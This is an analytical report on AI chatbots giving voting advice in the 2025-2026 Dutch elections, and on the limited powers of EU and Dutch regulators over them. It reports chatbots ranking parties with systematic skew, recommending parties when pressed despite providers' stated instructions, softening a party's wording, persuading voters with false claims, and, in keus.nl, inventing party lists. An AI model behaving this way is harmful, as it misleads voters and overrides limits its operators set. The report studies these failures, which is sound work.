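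At the roundtable on 15 September, platforms such as Meta, Google and TikTok met researchers, civil society organisations, the Commission, the interior ministry, the Dutch media authority and the Dutch data protection authority. They discussed AI-generated content, recommendation algorithms, researchers' access to data and the viral spread of posts. The four themes did not include what chatbots tell voters. The data protection authority published its own test of four chatbots the following month.

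The minister's letter does not mention OpenAI or any other company known mainly for a chatbot. The ACM could have invited one even if it was not designated as a very large platform. *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle*, a briefing by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that advises parliament, notes that Reddit, Telegram and X were invited but unable to attend. Neither Reddit nor Telegram had that designation at the time. Inviting OpenAI would have created no new duties, but the ACM could have asked how ChatGPT responds to Dutch voters who want to know which party to choose.

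A week after the roundtable, a Dutch senator asked the invited experts what AI meant for the coming election. Koppenol replied that very large platforms must label AI-made content so that users can recognise it, and that the Commission supervises this. But Article 35 lists such labels only as one possible measure, for deceptive images, sound and video. They would not help with voting advice, because someone who asks ChatGPT which party to vote for already knows that the answer comes from AI. When Wezenbeek said "chatbot" at the hearing, she was describing networks of fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

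During the campaign the ACM handled 26 reports. Its retrospective, *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*, calls them an important source of information but does not say what they were about. The ACM also drew up an incident protocol, so that staff would know whom to contact about an urgent problem, and shared relevant information with the Commission.

The interior ministry had a separate arrangement with X, Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, which had agreed to give priority to its reports of posts that broke their terms of service. The ministry could not order them to remove anything. It used the arrangement to report posts on X and Meta that told people to vote for two candidates. Rijkaart (2026) explained to parliament in *Evaluatie Tweede Kamerverkiezing 29 oktober 2025* that anyone who followed this instruction would have cast an invalid vote.

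This kind of reporting works less well for assistants. If ChatGPT gave one voter the same instruction, there would be no public post for an official to find or a company to remove. OpenAI would have to change how the assistant answers the question and then test other wordings and languages. The voter would also have to notice the mistake. They might recognize a wrong polling date, but someone who receives one-sided advice usually has nothing to compare it with.

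Before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, the ACM tried to attract more reports. It informed local authorities and political parties about their rights, published an infographic and spoke to very large platforms and search engines about threats against local politicians. It received two reports and saw no sign that online platforms had endangered the elections, although researchers and civil society organisations complained about political advertisements and restricted access to public data. So few reports could mean that little went wrong or that few people knew where to report problems. They are not evidence either way about chatbots, because voters are unlikely to recognise a problem with a chatbot's advice.

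The ACM concluded that it depends on timely reports and on cooperation with researchers and civil society, and that it should also work on safe online debate outside election periods. Its retrospective does not mention chatbots. Continuous work would be useful for chatbots too, as the unannounced drop in Copilot's refusals in 2024 showed. Without waiting for complaints, the ACM could ask the main chatbots standard questions, or pay researchers to do so, and send the results to the Commission.

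### Reviews after the vote

The Commission's guidelines recommend that very large services evaluate their own measures after an election and publish a version of the results. On 10 December 2025 the ACM asked them to do this for the Dutch election by 30 January 2026, in time for the municipal campaign. Because its powers are limited, the ACM "invites" the companies to complete and publish the review and says it counts on their cooperation (ACM, 2025). It would pass on what it received to the Commission. Only the Commission can judge whether the companies' measures met the requirements of Article 35, and it can also ask for the confidential version of the review.

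Most of the figures on the ACM's list are suited to social media. They include how quickly a platform responded to reported posts, how many people had seen the content it acted against, and how often users broke its election rules. None of the figures on the list covers how often an assistant recommended a party, how accurate its answers were, or how many users asked. A search engine with an assistant could include such figures when reporting more generally on whether its measures worked, but the ACM did not ask for them. ChatGPT was not yet a very large service, so the request did not cover it.

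Full answers seemed unlikely because the large platforms had published few reviews of earlier elections. According to the Rathenau Instituut, Meta published reviews after the European elections and the French vote of 2024 but not after the German and Polish elections of 2025. TikTok published one only for Romania, and the other large platforms published none. In November 2025, the institute therefore suggested that Dutch members of parliament either ask the interior minister to press for publication or invite the platforms to share their reviews directly.

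Independent researchers could not easily fill the gap. The rules that give approved researchers access to a platform's internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, the day of the Dutch election. By the end of the year, the ACM had not approved anyone.

### The argument about speed

Several researchers and politicians think this system is too slow to protect voters. Romanian members of parliament Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna called the Commission's reaction to the events of 2024 "unacceptably slow" (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). They also objected that the procedures establish the facts long after an election has been damaged (Lupășteanu, *European Commission confirms investigation into Romania's elections and TikTok's interference*, 2026). In the Netherlands, researchers who studied the 2025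 campaign concluded that regulation under the Digital Services Act was not having the desired effect.

Months before the Romanian complaint, Wezenbeek told the Dutch senators that the Commission must establish facts objectively, even when a whole society is convinced that something went wrong. It may find that the rumours were unfounded. A company under investigation can inspect the file, respond to provisional conclusions and challenge a fine before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The Dutch interior minister also wrote that enforcement takes thorough investigation, "and thus time", and praised the Commission's energy. Regnier defended the timing of the Romanian case by pointing out that the Commission first had to analyse the evidence from Bucharest.

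These safeguards matter, especially when a regulator intervenes in political debate, but they make fines slow. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before any fine if it finds a probable breach and a risk of serious harm to users. In April 2024 it announced that it intended to suspend a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, and TikTok withdrew the programme within days. An order about political content would be more sensitive and would need strong evidence of a breach. However, if an assistant that belonged to a designated service repeatedly gave a wrong polling date, the Commission could demand a correction before the vote without taking sides between parties.

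In its answer to the researchers, the Dutch government said it had commissioned studies of possible changes to platforms and wanted to use the results in the EU's 2027 evaluation of the Digital Services Act (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). According to the same letter, dated 1 June 2026, the interior ministry was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about their responsibility for careful and reliable information around elections. The ministry was therefore in direct contact with companies whose main products are assistants, but it is not a regulator and cannot impose requirements on either of them under the Act.

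## The Dutch data protection authority's test of October 2025 and later measurements

A test by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led to the interior ministry's talks with chatbot companies. On 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election, the authority announced that four well-known chatbots gave distorted voting advice, and it urged voters not to rely on them. The test measured only voting advice, for which the 2023 study of Bing Chat had produced no separate figure.

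### Four chatbots and 200 profiles per party

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had seen press reports about chatbots whose voting advice was slanted, random or wrong. Chatbots had also become a source of news for 5% of Dutch people and 11% of those aged 18 to 34, according to its periodic report on algorithms, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

The authority's staff used the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas to write voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. The staff gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, asked for the top three parties for each profile, and compared the answers with the party each profile was written to match.

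In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top-ranked party was either GroenLinks-PvdA or Geert Wilders' far-right Party for Freedom (PVV). For one chatbot, which *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) does not name, the share was above 80%. If the four chatbots are weighted equally, the other three averaged about 48%.

Every party had the same number of profiles, so a chatbot that always found the right party would have put each of them first equally often. If the test covered all fifteen parties that had won seats at the previous election, any two should together have come first in about 13% of cases, and the chatbots put one of this pair first more than four times as often.

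| Place in the chatbots' advice | Parties | Seats won on 29 October 2025 (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| First in over 56% of cases together | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | 26 and 20 |
| Recommended surprisingly often | JA21 | 9 |
| First much less often | D66, VVD, SP, Party for the Animals | 26, 22, 3 and 3 |
| Almost never first | CDA, BBB, SGP, DENK | 18, 4, 3 and 3 |

Not all of the parties the chatbots neglected were small. The chatbots almost never put the CDA first, even when a profile matched its views exactly, and it went on to win 18 seats. The seat counts do not show what the chatbots should have answered, because the profiles were not a sample of voters.

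The distortion also affected the race for second place. According to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), the PVV led the polls a week before the vote, but GroenLinks-PvdA and the CDA seemed to be catching up. All major parties had ruled out governing with the PVV, so the runner-up was likely to supply the next prime minister. The chatbots regularly directed people to one of these two rivals and hardly ever to the other. The liberal party D66 eventually overtook both.

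The authority calls the pattern a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots assigned most left-wing, progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing, conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never recommended parties in the centre. They would therefore have directed a voter near the centre to a party further to the left or right.

### What the design can show

The main strength of the test is that the authority knew the right answer, because each profile was based on one party. With real voters, nobody can say for certain which party suits them best. The profiles should also have been easy cases, since they followed a single party closely, while most people agree with one party on housing and another on defence. A chatbot that fails to match a list of the CDA's own positions to the CDA will probably do no better with a voter who shares only half of them.

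The comparison with the two voting advice applications is weaker than it looks, because a profile written from a party's answers to a questionnaire will nearly always lead back to that party when the same questionnaire is used. The test therefore shows that the chatbots failed to reproduce documented party positions, but not that StemWijzer gives real voters the best possible advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, point out that a questionnaire's recommendation also depends on its scoring rule, so two careful questionnaires can put different parties first for the same voter.

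The authority also distinguishes StemWijzer and Kieskompas from chatbots by saying that the two questionnaires do not give voting advice and only show which parties best fit a user's preferences. This distinction is odd, because a list of parties ranked for a particular user is effectively voting advice. The authority argues more convincingly that voters, journalists and researchers can check how the questionnaires reach their results but not how a chatbot does.

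The prompts were also unlike most real conversations. Each of the two questionnaires has about 30 statements, and few people would type that many opinions into ChatGPT. A voter is more likely to mention two or three concerns and then ask a follow-up question. The test of October 2025 does not show whether a chatbot given less information would recommend well-known parties even more often, ask what else matters to the voter, or decline to choose.

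The 56% figure counts only first places, although the chatbots had to name three parties. Someone whose best match came second would still have seen its name. It would be more useful to know how often each party appeared in the top three for its own 200 profiles. This would distinguish a chatbot that ranks a similar party just above the best match from one that leaves a party out altogether.

### Why the same parties kept coming up

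The authority stressed that the chatbots were not deliberately biased. Nobody had developed them as voting aids, and they drew on training data that outsiders cannot check and on online information that may be wrong or outdated. That fits van der Burgt's view that chatbots make the safe choice.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the authority saw only the chatbots' answers. It predicts that famous parties will do well. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA fit the prediction, but the less prominent JA21 does not. The VVD also fits poorly, because the chatbots put it first much less often than the leading pair even though it had supplied the prime minister for almost 14 years until 2024.

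The models may also have relied on outdated or mistaken information about where the parties stood. Or they may have favoured parties with a clear and simple profile, which are easier to match to a list of strong opinions than a party that wants compromise on most subjects. Researchers could test whether fame was the reason by giving the chatbots the same party programmes with the names removed. If the chatbots still favoured the same programmes, fame could not be the reason.

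### A warning without a decision

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ran this test as coordinator of algorithm and AI supervision in the Netherlands, a role it has held since January 2023 alongside its better-known work enforcing the GDPR. As coordinator, it looks for risks that cut across sectors, reports on them and advises others. For example, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) recommended giving elected representatives enough staff, money and independent expertise to keep control of the algorithms governments use. In this role, it cannot order a company to change a chatbot's answers.

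The authority can fine companies under the GDPR, but this test was not a GDPR investigation. The staff used fictional profiles and did not examine how the companies handle the political opinions that users share with them. The authority warned voters and called on providers to prevent their systems from giving voting advice. It also argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which is a separate legal question.

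The authority also has some powers under the Digital Services Act, but they would not have helped. It supervises Article 27, on the transparency of recommender systems, but only for services under Dutch supervision. Its report illustrates this limit with a lawsuit from the same campaign, in which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta for making it hard to choose a timeline without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. Neither the authority nor the ACM could act, because Meta is based in Ireland and both services are very large platforms. But private parties can ask a national court to enforce the Act directly, and the judge gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to find and keep, or pay penalties of up to €5 million.

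Meta appealed against the deadline and got until 31 December, two months after the election. Still, Bits of Freedom had obtained a binding order, which the authority could not issue. Bits of Freedom could get the order because the Act specifically requires platforms to offer such a timeline. No comparable rule requires a chatbot to recommend the right party, so a voter complaining about ChatGPT's advice would have had a much harder case.

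The interior ministry started its talks with the large chatbot providers because of the test, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). Neither this briefing nor the authority's summary of the test mentions whether the findings went to the European Commission. The Commission could have used them most easily for Gemini and Grok, whose owners already ran a designated search engine and a designated platform, respectively. It had less power over OpenAI and Mistral because neither ChatGPT nor Mistral's Le Chat was designated at the time.

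The authority's summary does not include a reply from any of the four companies either. It says that providers had earlier announced measures against voting advice, but that these often failed. Atkinson and Saproza cite, for example, OpenAI's statement before the 2024 American election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even if users explicitly asked. The models the two researchers tried usually named a party when pressed.

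In February 2026 the authority repeated its warning ahead of the municipal elections of 18 March. It also ran a second test, which it planned to present to the interior minister six days before the vote. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. Fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. The post also rates each chatbot's accuracy and tone, but gives no figures or method for the ratings.

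This gap is serious because local parties win a large share of the vote in Dutch municipal elections. It probably has a simpler cause than the distortion found in October. A model trained on almost no text about a local party cannot recommend that party, even if it treats the national parties fairly. Web search could help, but only if the party has published its positions and the chatbot searches for them.

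### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

A year after the Dutch test, Atkinson and Saproza, two political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, took a different approach, using the opinions of real people from a survey after the German federal election of February 2025. The 6,022 respondents, all of whom had voted, had stated their views on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only these answers and told it to recommend a party to each respondent.

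They measured the quality of a match with a formula that resembles the scoring rule of a voting advice application:

Match = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + w₃ × |x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is how important the issue is to the voter. A perfect match scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. The party positions came from a 2024 survey of political scientists.

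Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration (importance 5), at 4 on climate (importance 2) and at 6 on taxes (importance 3). Party A is at 10, 7 and 4 and scores −(5 + 6 + 6) = −17. Party B is at 7, 5 and 6 and scores −(10 + 2 + 0) = −12. Party B is the better match, but a chatbot that looked mainly at immigration, the issue the voter cares about most, would choose Party A because it is only one point away on that issue.

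Gemini named the same party as the formula for just under 70% of respondents. For just over half of respondents, the party it named matched their views on the three issues better than the one they had voted for. For just over a third, it named the party they had voted for, and for about 12%, it named a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

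These results are better for chatbots than the Dutch ones. They show that Gemini can usually turn a few stated preferences into a sensible match, but not that half of the respondents voted for the wrong party. People also vote based on pensions, defence, whom they trust and which coalition they want, and Gemini had no information on any of this. The researchers also scored Gemini on exactly the three issues they had given it, which gave it an advantage over the voters, who had made their choice for many reasons.

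It also made the same kind of error as the chatbots in the Dutch test. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19 to 20% under the formula and about 15% who said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the formula, and hardly ever chose the BSW, a party that split from Die Linke and is hard to place on the left-right scale. When it recommended the wrong party, it usually chose one from the same political camp. It recommended the AfD to voters whose best match was the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and the Social Democrats to many whose best match was Die Linke.

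The researchers suggest several causes. The AfD may appear more often in the training data, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Gemini may also favour parties that stand firmly on a voter's side of an issue over parties that are closer to the voter but lukewarm, as people do in some theories of voting. It would then recommend the AfD to moderate opponents of immigration. But the same logic should have helped Die Linke, which stands firmly on the other side, and Gemini almost never recommended it. The frequency of party names in the training data fits both results better, though it does not explain JA21's success in the Netherlands.

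The set-up was even further from a normal conversation than the Dutch one. The researchers uploaded files of 20 respondents each, with positions and priorities as numbers. A real user would describe her views in words, and the assistant might take earlier conversations into account. The researchers also tested only one model. Another assistant might have favoured a different party, and different wording might have changed Gemini's choices.

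The match improved most for people who knew or cared least about politics. The gain was 43% larger for respondents with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. Voting advice applications mainly attract young, educated and politically interested people, who need help least. If every assistant refused to give voting advice, as the Dutch authority wants, the people who would benefit most might get no advice at all.

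However, the same people are least likely to notice when the advice is skewed. A voter who follows politics may wonder why a chatbot recommends the AfD when her views are closer to the CDU/CSU, but someone with little interest in politics has no reason to doubt it. Whether advice or refusal serves such voters better depends on how large the errors are and whether companies can reduce them. One model's answers on three issues are too little evidence to decide this.

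### Errors with and without the evidence

The two tests did not give the chatbots the parties' positions. In the Polistemics benchmark, Peters and colleagues supplied GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash with passages on those positions. When the passages were clear, the models treated all parties in the German election similarly, with scores between 94% and 99%.

The models differed when the passage was missing, vague or contradictory. Without the passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen almost always warned that the information was missing, but then often answered from their training data. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. The benchmark counts them as failures. A voter might find a correct answer with a warning more useful than no answer, but she cannot tell which answers are wrong.

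When Qwen had no passage to work from, it scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke than on the other parties, mainly because it so often answered from memory. The results were similar for the Socialist Party and the PVV in the Dutch material. With newer parties such as the BSW in Germany and the BBB in the Netherlands, the models tended to merge two contradictory passages into one position without pointing out the conflict.

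Peters and colleagues also ran an experiment that the Dutch test lacked, replacing the party names with labels such as "Party A" while keeping the text the same. With real names, the models, especially GPT-5.4, often described a party's position in milder language than the party had used. They softened the AfD's wording most, and removing the name reduced the softening most for that party. This is good evidence that a party's name alone can change an answer, though it concerns the tone of a description, not the choice of a party.

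The scores warrant caution because other language models graded the answers and no people checked the grading. The models agreed least on this question of softened language. The scoring also gave all errors equal weight, so an unsupported detail counted as much as an invented main argument.

The results still help to explain the Dutch ones. The models can describe a small party fairly when they have a clear statement of its position. Chatbots therefore probably neglect the CDA or DENK because they work from memory, find poor sources or have to reduce many comparisons to one name, rather than because they cannot understand what these parties want. According to Peters and colleagues, earlier studies found that chatbots and models with access to documents deviated from official party positions by 25 to 54%. Reliable party documents would probably reduce such errors but might not correct the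 ranking. The Dutch authority could test this by repeating its experiment with the party manifestos added to half of the prompts.

Researchers in Denmark reached a similar verdict on chatbots, also without giving them any documents. Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) sums up their conclusion: chatbots are biased, and people should not use them for political advice. The team's research brief has the title *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?*

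The Dutch authority tested the voting advice that chatbots give, which can differ from how they answer political questions themselves. A model can answer much like a left-wing voter and still advise others to vote for the far right, because it bases that advice on their opinions. Several studies have found that language models' own answers lean left, yet Gemini recommended the AfD too often, an error that a regulator could not have predicted from Gemini's own answers.

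### Whether conversations change votes

Biased advice only affects an election if people follow it. Peters and colleagues cite several experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political opinions, even when the models were only supposed to inform. In one, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. About 20% of Trump's supporters supported him less strongly afterwards, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

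A larger study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested deliberate persuasion. Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

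The chatbots mainly used factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and those that argued for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. This matters for voting advice because chatbots usually give reasons for their recommendations. If a chatbot tells a Dutch voter that the PVV shares her view on housing, that claim may influence her more than the party's name, and she may not check it.

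Neither experiment shows how many votes ordinary voting advice changes. A shift of a few points on a scale does not mean that the same percentage of people switch parties, and American voters who already support one of two candidates differ from undecided voters in a country with fifteen parties. Dutch voters who ask a chatbot for advice may be easier to influence, since moving from GroenLinks-PvdA to D66 is a smaller step than moving from Trump to Harris, and the participants in these experiments had not asked for advice. But these Dutch voters may only want to confirm a choice they have already made.

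### What a regulator would have to measure

An authority supervising voting advice has to decide which property it cares about, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy, meaning whether the chatbot describes the parties' positions correctly, is the easiest to check. StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat already contain hundreds of documented positions, and an authority could ask about all of them in a day. But the Polistemics results suggest that it should also include questions on which a party has no position or has contradicted itself, and check whether the chatbot's answers make this clear.

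A chatbot can describe parties accurately and still treat them unequally. The profiles from the Dutch test are a good starting point for measuring equal treatment, provided that the authority publishes the results for each party. Suppose a chatbot matches 190 of the 200 PVV profiles to the PVV, but only 10 of the 200 CDA profiles to the CDA. It is right in half of these cases, but it gives good advice to nearly all voters close to the PVV and to very few close to the CDA. Counting how often a chatbot names each party shows this less clearly, because it may often name a party to voters who are not close to it.

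Two hundred profiles per party are enough to find large differences. If a chatbot recognises half of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points between two parties is just large enough to rule out chance. The authority would need to test every chatbot with this many profiles, and the profiles would have to differ from one another, because 200 near-copies of the CDA's programme would reveal little more than one. It would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, since even a good questionnaire will sometimes match a profile to the wrong party when two parties agree on most things.

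An authority can also test whether a chatbot's advice is consistent. It can enter the same profile ten times, reorder the statements, translate them or turn the list into an ordinary conversation, and count how often the first choice changes. The advice is worth little if a voter with the same opinions gets the PVV in the morning and D66 in the afternoon. But a chatbot that recommends the PVV to everyone is perfectly consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside the one for equal treatment. An authority that wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as the Dutch one does, has to vary the questions in the same way and count how often the chatbot still recommends a party.

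Persuasion is much harder to measure, because it requires human participants as well as prompts. A sound experiment would randomly assign undecided voters to a chatbot, a voting advice application or no help, and ask them afterwards how they had voted. Just before an election, a regulator would hesitate to send real voters to a chatbot it considers biased. It could use invented parties or run the experiment after the vote, but then the participants would have less at stake. To estimate the effect on an actual election, the regulator would also need the companies' logs.

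## AI-built voting aids in the Dutch municipal elections, and the powers of electoral authorities

In the weeks before the Dutch municipal elections of 18 March 2026, some voters took advice from a language model through small websites that presented themselves as local voting aids, rather than through ChatGPT or Gemini. The best known was keus.nl, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Particle.news' *AI Voting Tool Keus.nl Pulled Offline After Errors Trigger Political Scrutiny*, a digest of Dutch press reports, names its maker as Mark Keus, a 55-year-old IT specialist from Heteren.

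ProDemos (2025), the foundation that makes StemWijzer, offers municipalities a custom version for the local election. Where a municipality does not order one, voters may have no questionnaire about their own town. An AI-built site could fill this gap, because a programmer with access to a language model can offer something similar for every municipality at little cost.

### What went wrong at keus.nl

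General-purpose assistants hardly ever recommended a local party when the Dutch data protection authority tested them for these elections. The AI voting tool keus.nl did name local parties, but often the wrong ones. It recommended parties from Elburg to voters in Tilburg, more than 100 kilometres away, and in Waalwijk and De Ronde Venen it listed parties that were not standing. Particle.news' *Dutch Municipalities Warn Over AI Voting Tool's Errors, Promote Official Guides* adds that keus.nl invented a joint list of D66 and GroenLinks in Heerde. In Arnhem, it separated GroenLinks from the PvdA, although the two were standing together, and offered voters the PVV, which was not standing there. According to the Ministerie van BZK, local media also found AI-built voting aids that asked about subjects municipal councils do not decide.

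These errors are much easier to prove than the skewed rankings of October 2025. Anyone could see that keus.nl was wrong about the PVV in Arnhem by checking the official list of candidates. The data protection authority needed 200 profiles, and a judgement about which party fitted each one, to show that a chatbot ranked the CDA too low.

Keus had trouble repairing the site because each correction produced new errors. In a conventional voting advice application, correcting a party's name in the database fixes the error permanently, but when a language model supplies such details, a new instruction can change other answers too. Keus said that Claude sometimes made choices of its own. He also removed the source notes because they were often incorrect, but this made the advice harder to check.

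The site counted 70,766 uses before it closed. Even if each use came from a different person, that would be less than 1% of the electorate, and journalists and worried party members probably account for some of them. The effect on results nationwide must have been tiny, but in a small municipality a few dozen votes can decide the last council seat.

RTV Utrecht reported on the errors in De Ronde Venen on 18 February, and reports from Gouda and Leiden followed the next day. On 20 February Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament for the ChristenUnie, sent the interior minister 13 questions (*Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). By 25 February Keus had taken the site offline. He left a message calling it an interesting experiment that still had too many defects.

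Public criticism had therefore led to the withdrawal of keus.nl in about a week, which no regulator had attempted. But the site was run by one man, whom local parties could find and who had little reason to keep going. OpenAI would be unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT because of a report on regional television. The man also reported receiving insults and threats, which are a poor way to enforce standards.

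### The minister's answers of 13 March

Interior minister Pieter Heerma replied five days before the vote. His most important answer, in Bikker and Heerma's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), was that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that fail to provide reliable, transparent and understandable information. The ministry's officials had written in their briefing that they had no instruments to ban or regulate such tools.

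The answer concerns only the quality of the advice. Other laws still applied to keus.nl. The data protection authority, for example, could have examined how the site handled users' political opinions. A party that the site left out could have tried suing in a civil court, and some parties did threaten Keus with legal action. Bikker asked twice who was liable for wrong information. Both times Heerma referred her to an earlier answer that does not discuss liability, so parliament never learned whether the government thought such a claim could succeed.

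Heerma gave state neutrality as the reason for the gap. Voting aids are part of the public debate around elections, he wrote, and the government had so far neither taken a role in them nor influenced them. But he also wrote that he was examining whether the government could and should have a role, because AI was putting pressure on the reliability, clarity and transparency of voting aids.

Heerma also pointed to the AI Act, which classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, and said that the AI Office already supervised how model providers deal with systemic risks under that Act. Neither helped with keus.nl in March 2026. The Dutch law implementing the AI Act was still a draft, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply, whether they would fall on Keus or on Anthropic. Heerma wrote that national law was not sufficient to regulate other chatbots that people use as voting aids. He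 therefore relied on talks with the providers and warnings to voters.

By 4 March the ministry had spoken to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), a letter of that date, reports only that the contact would continue. Google, by contrast, confirmed on 17 February that its search engine would keep referring users to elkestemtelt.nl, the government's election website. A similar promise from OpenAI or Anthropic would be easy to check by asking the assistant how to vote and seeing whether it gives the link. It would help less when someone asks which party to choose, because the government's site does not recommend one.

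The Kiesraad, the Dutch electoral council, used its newsletter to ask municipalities to tell residents about the risks of AI voting aids. The association of municipalities called keus.nl a dangerous election experiment, and Heerde and Buren referred their residents to StemWijzer instead. Heerma advised voters to follow debates, read party programmes and talk to other people as well. He told parties that found errors in a voting aid to contact its maker.

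That last piece of advice works for a website with one maker and one set of results, but a local party cannot see what ChatGPT tells individual voters. Even if the party finds an error, it has to explain to a company abroad which of several hundred municipalities the error concerns, and many local parties consist of volunteers who are busy campaigning.

Heerma's further claim that answers stay unreliable even under very strict instructions is too sweeping. In tests by Peters and colleagues, models usually described a party's position well when they had a clear passage to work from. But a model can make mistakes when it has to supply facts about hundreds of local contests, as keus.nl shows. A better tool could take the list of parties from an official source and use the model only to explain their programmes.

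### How neutral the state has been

Dutch politicians had argued about voting aids before AI became the issue. In June 2024 Tjebbe van Oostenbruggen of the party NSC asked the government to examine quality requirements for tools such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In the debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verkiezingen*, he said that the Reclame Code Commissie oversees advertising and the Commissariaat voor de Media oversees the media, but no body ensures that a voting aid is not misleading. Both sectors have some form of supervision even though the government does not decide what newspapers print or what advertisers show.

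Hugo de Jonge, then interior minister, strongly opposed the idea. He argued that voting aids fall under Article 7 of the Dutch constitution, which protects free expression and the press, and that his ministry should not become a "Ministry of Truth". He also objected on practical grounds that, to judge whether a voting aid had described a party correctly, officials would have to decide what the party meant by its own programme. He thought parties should explain their programmes themselves and challenge the makers of voting aids where necessary.

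On 18 June 2024 parliament rejected an amended version of the proposal. Only NSC and JA21 voted for it (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The farmers' party BBB said the plan conflicted with free and independent elections and with press freedom.

De Jonge's objection applies most strongly to a ministry that grades descriptions of political parties. A minister belongs to a party, so a ruling on whether StemWijzer had treated the opposition fairly would look partisan even if it were correct. The objection is weaker against an independent body, which Van Oostenbruggen had in mind when he compared voting aids with the media, and weaker still against rules about plain facts. A rule requiring voting aids to list every party standing in Arnhem, and no others, would favour none of them and would not require anyone to interpret a manifesto.

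The state is also more involved in voting aids than the ministers suggest. Municipalities order local versions of StemWijzer from ProDemos, and the national government helps fund the foundation. This does not mean they control the questions, but a municipality that has paid for one voting aid has a stake when it warns against another. Published minimum standards would give it a better basis for the warning.

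### The evaluation of July 2026

In March Heerma promised to report back in his evaluation of the municipal elections. The evaluation is a letter of 2 July, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), which has the same title as the March letter. Its only paragraph on AI voting advice contains no decision on a government role. Heerma wrote that the role needed more clarity and that he was studying how to anchor democratic values in AI applications. He would involve experts and organisations such as the data protection authority, and would consider both opportunities and risks.

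With this paragraph he declared his promise to Bikker fulfilled, but the question had become vaguer since March, when he was asking whether the government should secure the reliability, clarity and transparency of voting aids. By July he was asking about democratic values in AI applications generally, with the aim of making online debate more resilient. He set no date for the results, although the next Dutch elections, for the provinces and water boards, are on 17 March 2027.

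The government moved faster on foreign interference. In the same letter, Heerma announced legislation and a new organisation to detect foreign manipulation of information, with a progress report due at the end of the year. An annex, *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de Tweede Kamer verkiezing* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), gives the same plan in response to the OSCE, which had observed the October election and suggested a legal framework for monitoring the digital environment around elections, with clear mandates for the authorities involved. An organisation that looks for foreign manipulation would have had no reason to examine keus.nl, because a Dutchman built it openly.

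### What four institutions could do

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the Kiesraad as the Netherlands' independent central election body. Its seven members are appointed by royal decree for four years. It registers party names, assesses candidate lists and determines results. In March 2026 it also had, for the first time, a central role in instructing and assessing those who run municipal elections. All these powers concern the vote itself and do not let it supervise what a company or private citizen tells voters, including through a voting aid.

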